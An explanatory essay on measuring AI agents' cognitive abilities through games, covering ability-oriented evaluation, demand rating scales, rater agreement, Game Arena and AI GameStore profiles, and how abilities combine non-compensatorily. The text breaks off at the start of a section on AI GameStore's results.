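# Using games to identify which cognitive abilities an AI agent has

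## What a game score does and does not show about ability

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence since the field began. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, a computer can play it thousands of times, and people can follow the play. The score measures how well an AI system played, but researchers often want to know whether the system can remember where things are, plan ahead, react in time, or work out what an opponent will do next. Most games require several of these cognitive abilities at once, so a single score seldom shows which ones a system used or lacked. Researchers working on this problem borrow from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities in people, and from experiments on animals.

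### The basic terms in one small game

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which researchers give AI systems tasks from the study of animal cognition. In the easiest tasks, the player has to reach a reward somewhere in an open arena. The player receives its view as pixels, along with its velocity and points, and chooses among four actions (forwards, backwards, rotate left, rotate right). It loses points as time passes, and the game ends when it takes the reward or runs out of time.

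The *agent* is the AI system that chooses the moves, either a trained game player or a language model connected to the game. A *task instance* is one version of the task, such as one with a small yellow reward far behind the agent. An *episode* is one complete play of an instance. The *demands* of an instance are how much of each ability it requires. For example, a distant reward requires more navigation ability than a near one, and a small reward requires sharper vision. An *ability* is a lasting property of the agent that determines how demanding a task of a given kind it can handle. An *ability profile* lists an agent's estimated levels on several abilities, with the uncertainty of each estimate.

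A game score measures an agent and its harness together. The *harness* is the software that shows the game to the agent and passes on its moves. It may also add notes, memory or pauses. In fetch, a harness that supplied the coordinates of the reward in place of the picture would remove most of the demand on vision, so an agent with poor vision would play well. A harness that paused the game while the agent was thinking would remove the demand on speed. *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) points out that game-playing programs nearly always receive information that human players have to infer, such as a summary of the state of the game, or a simulator for trying out moves in advance.

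### How a score can rise while the agent stays the same

In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) criticise average scores using the example of an agent that reaches the reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If testers add 1,000 trials in which the reward lies directly in front of the agent, and it solves them all, its total becomes 1,050 out of 1,100. Its success rate rises from 50% to about 95%, although its ability to navigate has not changed.

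The arithmetic behind this is general. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes an agent's average performance as

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)]

Here μ is a task instance, E[R(μ)] is the agent's expected result on it, and p(μ) is its weight in the test. The expected results depend on the agent, but the testers choose the weights. In the example, the added trials reduce the weight of the original trials from 1 to 1/11, so the score becomes 1/11 × 0.5 + 10/11 × 1, or about 0.95. If the testers had added 1,000 impossible trials instead, the same agent would have scored under 0.05.

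In games for two or more players, the opponents serve as the test instances. A chess rating measures a player relative to the others who took part, so an agent can rise in a ranking because the other players got weaker. Hernández-Orallo observes that results from two competitions are hard to compare unless some players entered both.

Burnell and colleagues propose instead sorting the instances into cells by their demands (small rewards at long range, large rewards at short range, and so on), taking the agent's success rate within each cell, and averaging over the cells. The thousand easy trials then fall into one cell, which counts once however many trials it holds. The choice of cells still matters, since a test with no distant rewards can't show how an agent copes with distance. For the 68 agents in their data, which came from a 2019 competition, this measure and the plain success rate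 correlated at 0.96. The two may hardly differ on a fixed and reasonably varied test set, but they diverge when someone changes the proportions of different kinds of instances.

### Doing a task and having an ability

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows individuals to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be sufficient. Driving a car, for example, requires spatial ability and much else. He also distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs, or properties that researchers infer from behaviour rather than observe directly.

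A claim about performance on a task is narrower than a claim about an ability. Someone who wants a chess program needs to know how well it plays chess, and a large enough sample of games will show that. A claim about an ability also covers tasks that were not in the test. If fetch measures navigation, an agent's results in fetch should help predict how well it gets around a maze it has never seen. If they don't, the test measured performance at fetch rather than navigation.

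Failure is hard to interpret for the same reason. A test of object permanence, the understanding that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight, may require the agent to choose by travelling to one of several places. Burnell and colleagues note that an agent that navigates badly will consistently fail such a test, whatever it understands about hidden objects. They suggest first finding out how far and how reliably the agent can travel, then testing object permanence within those limits, or leaving the test out if that is impossible.

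Even success at a task proves that an agent has an ability only if the task really requires that ability. Hernández-Orallo describes a program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, in fewer than 1,000 lines of code, to take IQ tests. It averaged about 96 across twelve tests, close to the human average. The program recognised the type of question and applied a method that Sanghi and Dowe had prepared for that type, and they were explicit that it was not intelligent. Questions that require reasoning from people required much less from this program because its programmers had seen that kind of question beforehand.

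### From chess to ability-oriented evaluation

Chess is the oldest and best-known example of this difficulty. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose the game partly because people generally thought that skilful play required "thinking". He wrote that a machine that played well would force us either to admit the possibility of mechanized thinking or to restrict our concept of thinking further. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected more. He wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*).

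Shannon's own paper already gave reason to doubt this, because it described a procedure for playing chess that would not help with solving a crossword or finding lost keys. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a set depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Then it works backwards, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best outcome.

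IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using search of this general kind on very fast hardware. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) reports that nearly all commentators concluded that chess must not require intelligence, since search and a large database were enough. This was Shannon's second option. Schaul and his co-authors object that the commentators changed the standard once a machine had met it. They have a point, but so did the commentators. Before 1997 people had assumed that a strong chess player must have some broad power of thought, because strong human players do, and Deep Blue was a strong player without it.

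One response was to test each system on many games, so that a program built for a single game would do poorly. In the Stanford General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games at the start and must play without human help. The Arcade Learning Environment provides a set of Atari 2600 video games through a single interface. But this breadth has limits. Hernández-Orallo remarks that many good players in the Stanford competition would be helpless at the Atari games, and vice versa.

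Schaul and colleagues took the idea of many games as far as it would go. They started from a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in 2007, under which an agent's intelligence is its expected reward summed over all computable environments, each with a weight of 2^(−K). K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. No procedure can compute K in general. The 2011 proposal therefore restricts the environments to games in a *game description language*, a notation in which a short text specifies a whole game, and replaces K with a quantity that testers can calculate:

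K = l + log τ

where l is the length of the game's description and τ is the computing time that one episode is expected to take. One more bit of description halves a game's weight, and so does a doubling of the running time.

Testers would then draw games at random with probabilities proportional to these weights. The agent gets a time budget for each game and chooses how long to practise before switching irreversibly to a phase in which results count. Its average result over the sampled games estimates its general game intelligence, and the estimate improves as testing continues. Schaul and his co-authors preferred games that continue while the agent is deciding, so that slow agents do worse where speed matters.

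The proposal to rank agents by their scores on randomly drawn games allows for most of those games being trivial or hopeless. It argues that every agent of minimal intelligence learns the trivial games and every agent fails the hopeless ones, so the interesting games decide the ranking. This is right about padding, since a thousand easy fetch trials would raise every agent's score without changing the order. But the ranking still depends on the mix of interesting games. Suppose one agent wins 90% of maze games and 10% of dodging games, and another has the opposite record. The first will look more intelligent if the language used to generate the games produces more mazes, and the second will if it produces more dodging games. The proposal partly concedes this by granting that a language limited to a narrow domain will mostly test the skills of that domain. Even a perfect sample would produce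 a single number, which wouldn't show what the agent was good at.

Lehman and Miikkulainen preferred existing video games to generated ones. They wanted a diverse set of games that was not announced in advance, with the agent limited to the picture, sound and controls that a human player gets. They suggested calling an agent human-level if its average ranking beat half of the human players on the same games. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) surveyed new test platforms, including some built on Minecraft, Doom and StarCraft, and OpenAI's Universe, which came with 1,000 environments. They described the platforms as "an unstructured collection of tasks", with no clear criteria for which tasks to include or how to weight them. They compared this to the early years of psychometrics and called for work linking tasks to the abilities they draw on, either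 from theory or by analysing the results of many AI systems.

That request sums up *ability-oriented evaluation*, which describes a system by its abilities, whereas *task-oriented evaluation* describes it by its results on the tasks it was built for. Hernández-Orallo had argued that task-oriented evaluation is enough for a specialised program. A general system, however, will meet tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and its results on past tasks are a poor guide to how it will do on those unless they provide information about its abilities. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, still relies on this distinction and adds that information about abilities is relevant to how a system will behave when conditions change or things go wrong.

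Ability-oriented evaluation takes more preparation than task-oriented evaluation, where the task itself defines success. Evaluators must first conceptualise the ability, then find exercises that really require it. When Hernández-Orallo argued for this approach, he described it as barely begun in AI. His later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, lists 14 abilities for characterising AI systems, and some current game suites include ability ratings for each game.

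### What an ability profile is for

Two agents in the fetch data, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates. Burnell and colleagues broke the results down by the size and distance of the reward and found that the agents failed in different situations. Juohmaru did well only when rewards were large and close, which suggests a limit on how small or distant a target it could handle. Sparklemotion's failures were scattered across all sizes and distances. It also did much better when the reward was on one side of it than on the other, which should not matter in an open arena and suggests a fault in how it steers or sees. A developer would repair the two agents differently, and someone choosing one to deploy might well prefer Juohmaru because its failures are easier to predict.

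Foresight of this kind can be checked. Burnell and colleagues set aside a quarter of the competition results and tried to predict them from the rest:

| Basis for the prediction | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predict success | 45.3% |
| Each agent's own average success rate | 33.6% |
| The agent's identity, plus the size and distance of the reward and whether it lay in front or behind | 20.6% |
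| The agent's identity, plus every recorded feature of the instance | 19.7% |

Three well-chosen demands predicted results almost as accurately as everything on record, and much more accurately than the agent's average score, the figure a leaderboard would show. All the predictions were for fetch, so the improvement has been shown only for new instances of a familiar game. To predict results in a different game, a tester needs to know which abilities both games require and how much of each ability each game demands.

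## Rating games by the abilities they demand

The quickest way to link games with abilities is to name one ability for each game. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, did this for a public platform, run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, on which language models play games against each other. The platform used chess to measure reasoning and planning, Werewolf (a party game of hidden roles) to measure social deduction, and poker to measure how models handle risk. Labels like these show why someone picked a game, but a tester can't calculate with them, and they leave out the other abilities the game requires. For example, Kelly writes that poker also involves inferring the opponent's hand and adapting to the opponent's style, neither of which is quite the same as handling risk.

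Ratings replace a game's single label with a number for each ability. The testers choose a list of abilities, write a scale for each one, and ask people who know the games to rate every game on every scale. They check how well the raters agree, average the ratings, and combine the averages with the agents' results to produce an ability profile. Each of the earlier choices affects what the profile can show.

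### Four lists of abilities

Researchers have no agreed list of cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list has ten components, each worth 10 points out of 100: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 overall, with all 10 points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage.

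*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's list of ten "faculties", drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several of the basic ones together.

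Both lists try to cover a whole mind, and parts of them, such as auditory processing, have no role in a silent board game. Researchers with particular games to describe have written shorter lists. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, use six "constructs" for the games on Game Arena:

- search and planning, which means thinking through future turns and replies;
- tactical and constraint reasoning, about threats, blocks and forced moves that play out within a turn or two;
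- spatial and topological reasoning, about the layout of the board;
- uncertainty and belief reasoning, about hidden or random parts of the game;
- social and mental-state reasoning, about what other players believe, want and will do;
- language and pragmatics, which covers giving and interpreting verbal clues.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 short games from popular titles on the Apple App Store and Steam and rated them on seven abilities: visual processing, spatial-temporal coordination, memory, planning, world-model learning (discovering unstated rules), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

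The lists differ most on the abilities that many games are supposed to test. Opponent modelling here means working out what another player knows, wants or will do next.

| List | Speed | Memory | Opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI*, ten components | A component of its own, which includes simple and choice reaction time | Three components: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval | Theory of mind, under on-the-spot reasoning |
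| DeepMind, ten faculties | Outside the faculties, as a separate measure of performance | A faculty of its own, but working memory comes under executive functions | Theory of mind, under social cognition |
| Game Arena, six constructs | None | None | Social and mental-state reasoning |
| AI GameStore, seven abilities | Part of spatial-temporal coordination | An ability of its own | Social reasoning |

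Two testers who both report a "reasoning" score may disagree about whether it includes guessing what an opponent is thinking, but this matters less if they also publish the narrower scores that make it up. Leaving out an ability entirely is harder to correct for. An agent that forgets how its opponent bet in earlier hands will lose money at poker. Game Arena has no construct for memory, so the loss will lower the agent's scores on the constructs poker is rated on, mainly belief and social reasoning.

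### What DeepMind asks of a task

The DeepMind paper proposes to score each faculty with a set of tasks and lists five requirements for them. The tasks should target specific abilities, and each faculty should have some that test it alone, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. They should be held out, meaning the AI system could not have seen them or their solutions in training. A third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in how hard people find them and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI. Finally, each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because the format itself can raise or lower scores.

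A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, and the system's score on a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues warn that the score may not reflect the system's general ability if the tasks fail to isolate the faculty. They list this as a source of uncertainty, along with poorly made tasks and random variation between runs, and want every profile to report it.

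They also think existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google announced the framework and opened a Kaggle hackathon to design evaluations for five of the abilities.

Existing games can meet some of these requirements. AI GameStore, for example, keeps 90 of its 100 games private. But whole games are poor at isolating a single ability. In Game Arena's ratings, all ten games score at least 3.5 out of 5 on two or more constructs. Rating a game is therefore a second-best method, for when the tester can't build a task that demands only one ability and has to record the mixture instead.

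### Writing the scales

A bare instruction to rate a game's memory demand from 0 to 5 would leave each rater to decide what a 3 means. An anchored scale describes the levels. Ying and colleagues wrote a description for every level of every ability, nearly always with an example. Their memory scale runs like this:

| Level | What the game requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the current view | Clicking when a light turns green |
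| 1 | Basic information from a moment ago, which isn't critical | Remembering which way a character was walking |
| 2 | Several items for a few seconds | A card game of finding matching pairs |
| 3 | Combining information over a longer stretch | A maze in which only the immediate surroundings are visible |
| 4 | Several kinds of information over a long time | Tracking resources and enemy positions in a strategy game |
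| 5 | Large, varied information over very long periods | A role-playing game in which events from hours ago affect a decision |

The scale for social reasoning starts with games in which other agents don't matter, such as sudoku. A game with an enemy that patrols back and forth on a platform is level 1, because the player benefits from noticing the enemy but doesn't need to explain its behaviour. Many games with opponents require little opponent modelling. Level 4 requires explicit reasoning about what someone else believes, and level 5 requires this for a group of people with different beliefs about each other.

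Scales like these describe a game without reference to other games or players, so a puzzle's rating doesn't drop when a new agent solves it easily. Ratings for two abilities can also rise together, since a game can be a 4 on both. But the scales combine different demands into one number. On the memory scale, the amount, variety and duration of what a player must remember all increase together, so a game that requires remembering two items for an hour has no obvious level.

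Game Arena's scales define only the lowest and highest scores, so the raters had to decide for themselves what the scores in between meant. For social reasoning, 0 means the opponent is irrelevant beyond the position on the board, and 5 means success depends almost entirely on coordinating with or manipulating another player.

Written scales also allow a language model to do the rating. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used one to rate text questions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Each question has 18 ratings on scales that run from 0 to "5+", which leaves room for demands above the highest description. To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues compared them with human judgements and used the Delphi method, in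 which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing those of the group. The AI GameStore scales are partly based on this work, but people did the rating there.

Even before any agent plays, ratings show which abilities a set of games leaves out. Ying and colleagues sorted their 100 games by highest-rated ability. Spatial-temporal coordination was the sole highest-rated ability in 39 games, social reasoning in one, and memory in none. The average memory demand was 0.2 out of 5. Results from such a set can reveal little about memory by itself, however many agents play.

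### How far raters agree

If two experts give the same game a 1 and a 4 for planning, their average of 2.5 describes neither opinion. Both projects measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than if someone had shuffled their ratings. For AI GameStore, three of the paper's authors rated every game independently and reached 0.81 overall, with values from 0.56 to 0.84 for individual abilities. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a single set of ratings.

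Game Arena used 15 AI research scientists who specialised in game research or were game enthusiasts. None was an author of the paper. This makes their agreement more informative, because people who wrote a scale together may share unwritten ideas about how to apply it. The raters skipped games they didn't know. Their overall agreement was 0.745, measured with the version of alpha for ordered ratings. The table shows each game's number of raters, their agreement, and their average ratings rounded to one decimal place.

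| Game | Planning | Tactical | Spatial | Belief | Social | Language | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Checkers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Four in a Row | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Lines of Action | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.82 |
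| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Coin Game | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.44 |

The overall alpha looks respectable partly because some contrasts are obvious. Chess, for example, clearly involves a lot of planning and hardly any language. Agreement was lowest for Dark Hex and Coin Game. In Dark Hex, the players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. In Coin Game, two teammates collect coins on a grid without being able to communicate. Both games combine a fair amount of planning with a lot of hidden information, so they could best help separate those two demands, but only four people rated Dark Hex and three rated Coin Game.

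The other games mostly fall into two groups. Board games with no hidden information rate high on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning and low on belief and social reasoning, while card and word games show the reverse. Across the ten games, planning ratings correlate at about 0.92 with tactical ratings and 0.90 with spatial ratings. Belief and social ratings also correlate at about 0.92. An agent's results in these games can show that it is better at one group than the other, but they do little to distinguish planning from spatial reasoning.

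### From game ratings to model profiles

Plomecka and colleagues describe two layers in their method. The first covers properties that follow from the rules: whether players see everything, whether chance plays a part, how the payoffs work, whether players can communicate, how the positions are structured, and how far ahead players must look. They also record whether the game has been solved and whether moving first helps. For example, Four in a Row is a forced win for the first player, while perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The second layer is the six constructs. Plomecka and colleagues argue that a game's demands follow from its rules rather than from ad-hoc labels.

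That is a good principle, but people still assign the numbers in the second layer, and a game's rules only limit which ratings are sensible. For example, Lines of Action is a board game in which players try to join all their pieces into one group, and both players see the whole board. It should score 0 for belief reasoning, according to the description at the bottom of that scale, but its three raters gave it an average of 1.

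The results side of the calculation covers 39 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which played 147,015 episodes. For the overall leaderboard, the researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a rating so that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Each game has the same total weight in the leaderboard, regardless of how many episodes the models played.

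For the profiles, they fit separate ratings within each game and convert them into margins. A model's margin against an opponent is its predicted chance of winning minus 0.5, so an even match has a margin of 0. They average these margins over all the opponents in the game. The model's raw score on a construct is then

score = average over games of (margin in the game × the game's rating on the construct)

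Good results in chess therefore add a lot to a model's planning score and almost nothing to its language score. The last step rescales the scores for each ability so that the lowest of the 39 models gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

Some details of the calculation affect which models get credit for which abilities. The separate fit pulls ratings strongly towards zero, so no margin exceeds 0.015. The range of the models' ratings within a game varies from 0.6 to 9.9 points, and a game with a wide range moves the profile far more than one with a narrow range, whatever its demand ratings. In Bargaining, where two players divide items without knowing how much the other values them, the fitting procedure stopped early and left the ratings at 0.43 of their proper scale. Bargaining therefore counts for less than half as much as it should under the formula, although it is one of the highest-rated games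 for belief and social reasoning.

The main example of the profiles compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first release of the leaderboard, which had 23 models, their overall ratings were 247.0 and 243.3, a difference that predicts almost even results. With 39 models in the pool, the gap grew, with ratings of 248.2 and 221.8. In their profiles, Opus 5 is higher on planning, tactical and spatial reasoning, and Sol is higher on belief, social reasoning and language.

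The direct matches between Opus 5 and Sol mostly fit this description. Opus 5 won 54 matches, drew one and lost 13 across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action. Sol won 118 poker matches and lost 82. In Bargaining, Sol won 8, drew 12 and lost 2.

I would be more hesitant to say which abilities explain the difference, though. Sol won all eight games of chess, which has the highest planning rating of the ten. Opus 5 won 25 of the 40 matches at Dark Hex, where the opponent's stones are hidden. Opus 5 has no active results in Word Association, and no other game has a language rating above 1.1, so the language comparison is based on very little evidence.

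The two models' profiles may partly reflect how much each model reasoned in each game, rather than its abilities. Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, and Sol used just over twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. This can't be the full explanation, because Opus 5 also used three times as many tokens as Sol in Coin Game, where each model won seven games and 26 were drawn.

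Averaging can also hide a model's failure at a single game. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking with 424.1 points and reaches the upper end of all six constructs. Its profile doesn't show that it has the lowest rating of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a game that the raters gave a 4 each for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning.

Plomecka and colleagues describe the profiles as relative summaries, not absolute measurements of ability. A score of 1 for planning means only that no other model in the pool scored higher, so it depends on which other models were tested, much as a chess rating depends on the other players. They also list the reliance on expert judgement as a limitation, with as few as three raters for some games, and suggest repeating the survey. The profiles could be recalculated from the new ratings without playing any more episodes.

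### How one ability leaks into another's score

Even with more raters and a fixed pool of models, the formula itself would still have a problem. Suppose game A has a planning demand of 5 and a social demand of 1, and game B has a planning demand of 1 and a social demand of 5. Model X has a margin of +0.10 in game A and −0.10 in game B. Model Y has a margin of +0.10 in both.

The demand-weighted average gives these planning scores:

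- X: (5 × 0.10 + 1 × (−0.10)) / 2 = 0.20
- Y: (5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.10) / 2 = 0.30

The two models did equally well in game A, the planning game. Y is rated the better planner only because it did better in game B, which mostly tests social reasoning.

Another approach is to ask which abilities would have produced the margins. Suppose that a margin is the sum of each demand times the matching ability, with p for planning and s for social reasoning. For X, this gives two equations:

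5p + s = 0.10
p + 5s = −0.10

The solution for X is p = 0.025 and s = −0.025. For Y, both equations equal 0.10, so p = s = 0.10/6, or about 0.017. X is now the better planner. Under the assumption, X must have made up the difference by planning, because it matched Y in game A despite being worse at the social part.

Substituting the equations into the weighted average gives a planning score of 13p + 5s, which explains the first answer: the score includes a good deal of social ability. Whenever a game demands two abilities, each contributes to the other's score. Because demand ratings are never negative, the other games cannot cancel that contribution.

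Other abilities affect the planning score more with Game Arena's actual ratings. If the same additive assumption held there, spatial ability would count toward the planning score about 80% as much as planning itself, and social ability about 38% as much. This would help explain how a model that is strong in most games can look strong in every ability.

Solving the equations treats the ratings as exact and assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which may be false. The estimates also become more sensitive to errors when games have similar demands. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the margin for game A would change Y's planning estimate by an eighth. If the demands were 5 and 4 in one game and 4 and 5 in the other, the same error would change it by half. Game Arena's planning and spatial ratings are nearly that hard to tell apart.

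Ying and colleagues ran into this difficulty with regression, which finds the best-fitting solution to many such equations at once. Even with 100 games, the estimates were not robust because too few games covered some abilities. They concluded that they needed to look for games with the missing combinations of demands.

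## Why most games need several abilities at once

In most games, an agent with poor vision can't make up for it by planning well, although regression on demand ratings assumes it can. If the agent misreads the board, it plans from the wrong position, and good planning doesn't help much. How a game combines abilities therefore affects what its results can show about any one of them.

### Where the demands come from

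In Super Mario Bros., the player runs past pipes, gaps and enemies. For each new picture, a language model playing the game has to find the next pipe, recall how far its last jump went, and decide where to jump and for how long. *Lmgame Bench*, a set of slides by Hu, Huo and colleagues about testing models on six well-known games, reports that models could describe the scene and plan a jump over a pipe but chose the wrong length of jump, even with a record of earlier moves. The test software also sent only one picture after each action, so a model whose character was in mid-air couldn't tell how high it had jumped. The cause might be poor control, poor perception of movement or poor use of the record. The score is the distance Mario travels, which would be low in each case.

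*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen open models on 5,734 games made by independent developers. The models reasoned well about images but made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games. Recordings of play showed that they had trouble locating things on the screen, choosing controls, carrying out actions and correcting mistakes.

Most games require several abilities at once because their designers wanted to challenge a wide range of human skills. *Orak* (2025) rates twelve video games on the abilities they require of language models and finds that most need several at an advanced level. Two strategy games, StarCraft II and Slay the Spire, rate high on five abilities each.

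Designers also add demands as a game goes on, so that players keep learning. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and AI systems learn a set of small grid games. In the first level of one game, based on The Legend of Zelda, the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding or killing monsters. Later levels require more keys, and then the keys and doors move around. In some levels, elves carry them and run away from the player, who must then predict where the elves will go as well as find a route.

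### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a turn succeeds only if the agent sees the position correctly, remembers what it needs, makes a good plan and carries it out. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and the steps are independent, the whole turn succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

An agent that is fairly good at everything therefore fails more than half the time. An agent that was perfect at three of the steps and succeeded at the fourth 41% of the time would get the same result, so we can't tell from the result which kind of agent produced it.

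The weakest step also limits how much the others can help. If perception succeeds 10% of the time and memory 50% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, the agent succeeds 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5). Perfect memory would raise this to only 10%. With perfect perception, the same improvement in memory would raise the success rate from 50% to 100%. Poor perception can therefore hide the effect of memory, and a tester who compared the poor-perception agent with and without perfect memory might wrongly conclude that memory hardly matters in this game.

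Abilities that combine like this are *non-compensatory*, meaning that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. The overall probability of success can never exceed the probability of succeeding at the weakest step.

Small weaknesses also add up over a long game. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. If each of the four steps in a turn succeeds 99% of the time, an agent gets through 50 turns without an error about 13% of the time. If one of the steps drops to 95%, that chance falls to less than 2%. The same weakness matters much less in a game where players can recover from mistakes.

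The steps may not be independent. The success rate in the first example could be as high as 0.8 if all four tend to fail on the same difficult turns, or as low as 0.2 if they always fail on different turns.

An experiment in *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) shows the effect of a weak step. Six models played Sokoban with and without two additions to the harness. One replaced the picture of the board with a text list of objects and their positions. The other supplied a record of recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. The table shows average scores over three runs.

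| Model | Neither | Memory only | Text board only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Perception was clearly holding back o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the memory addition raised the score by 0.3 points with the picture and by 1.6 with the text board. The product rule would predict this, but scores varied so much between runs that three runs were too few to confirm it. The last three models scored zero even with both additions, so they must have had some other weakness, perhaps in planning. Because all their scores were zero, the experiment can't show whether the additions improved their perception or memory.

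The memory addition gave models lessons written by another model, OpenAI's o3, so it did more than help them remember. It had its largest effect in 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, where it raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.6 to 98.1. Random moves score about 100, so the addition mainly brought Llama up to roughly chance level.

### When one ability can replace another

Sometimes either of two abilities is enough. Kelly contrasts chess engines such as Stockfish, which evaluate millions of positions per second, with language models, which use pattern recognition to narrow down the moves worth considering. Both can find a good move, so the move alone doesn't show which ability the player used.

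Deep search can also replace a model of the opponent. An agent that moves first in Four in a Row and searches to the end of the game will win without knowing anything about its opponent. An agent that looks only two turns ahead might beat the same opponent by noticing that the opponent overlooks diagonals.

If either ability is enough, and the two succeed independently with probabilities a and b, the agent succeeds with probability

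1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

An agent that scores 0.8 for search and 0.1 for opponent modelling would succeed 82% of the time if either ability were enough to win, but only 8% of the time if the game required both.

Search can't always fully replace opponent modelling. In checkers, plain search treats all moves that keep a draw as equally good. An agent that understood its opponent could choose the move most likely to make that opponent err.

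A model can do well at a game by remembering its script instead of reasoning about it. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, players question witnesses and find contradictions in their evidence. *LMGAME-BENCH* found that models scored higher when their output was closer to fan-published transcripts. After the researchers changed names, paraphrased the text and required models to reason, this correlation disappeared, and the models' ranking instead followed the quality of their reasoning.

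If an agent succeeds at a game that requires several abilities at once, a tester can conclude that all of them were good enough. If it fails, the tester knows only that at least one wasn't. In other games, either of two abilities is enough. An agent that fails one of these wasn't good enough at either ability, but if it succeeds, the tester can't tell from the result which one it used.

### AI GameStore's results

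AI GameStore tested models on many games with different combinations of demands. Ying and colleagues used a language model to write simplified versions of 100 popular games, which people then tested and corrected. They had 106 people each play ten randomly chosen games for two minutes per game, so the median human score for each game comes from about eleven people.

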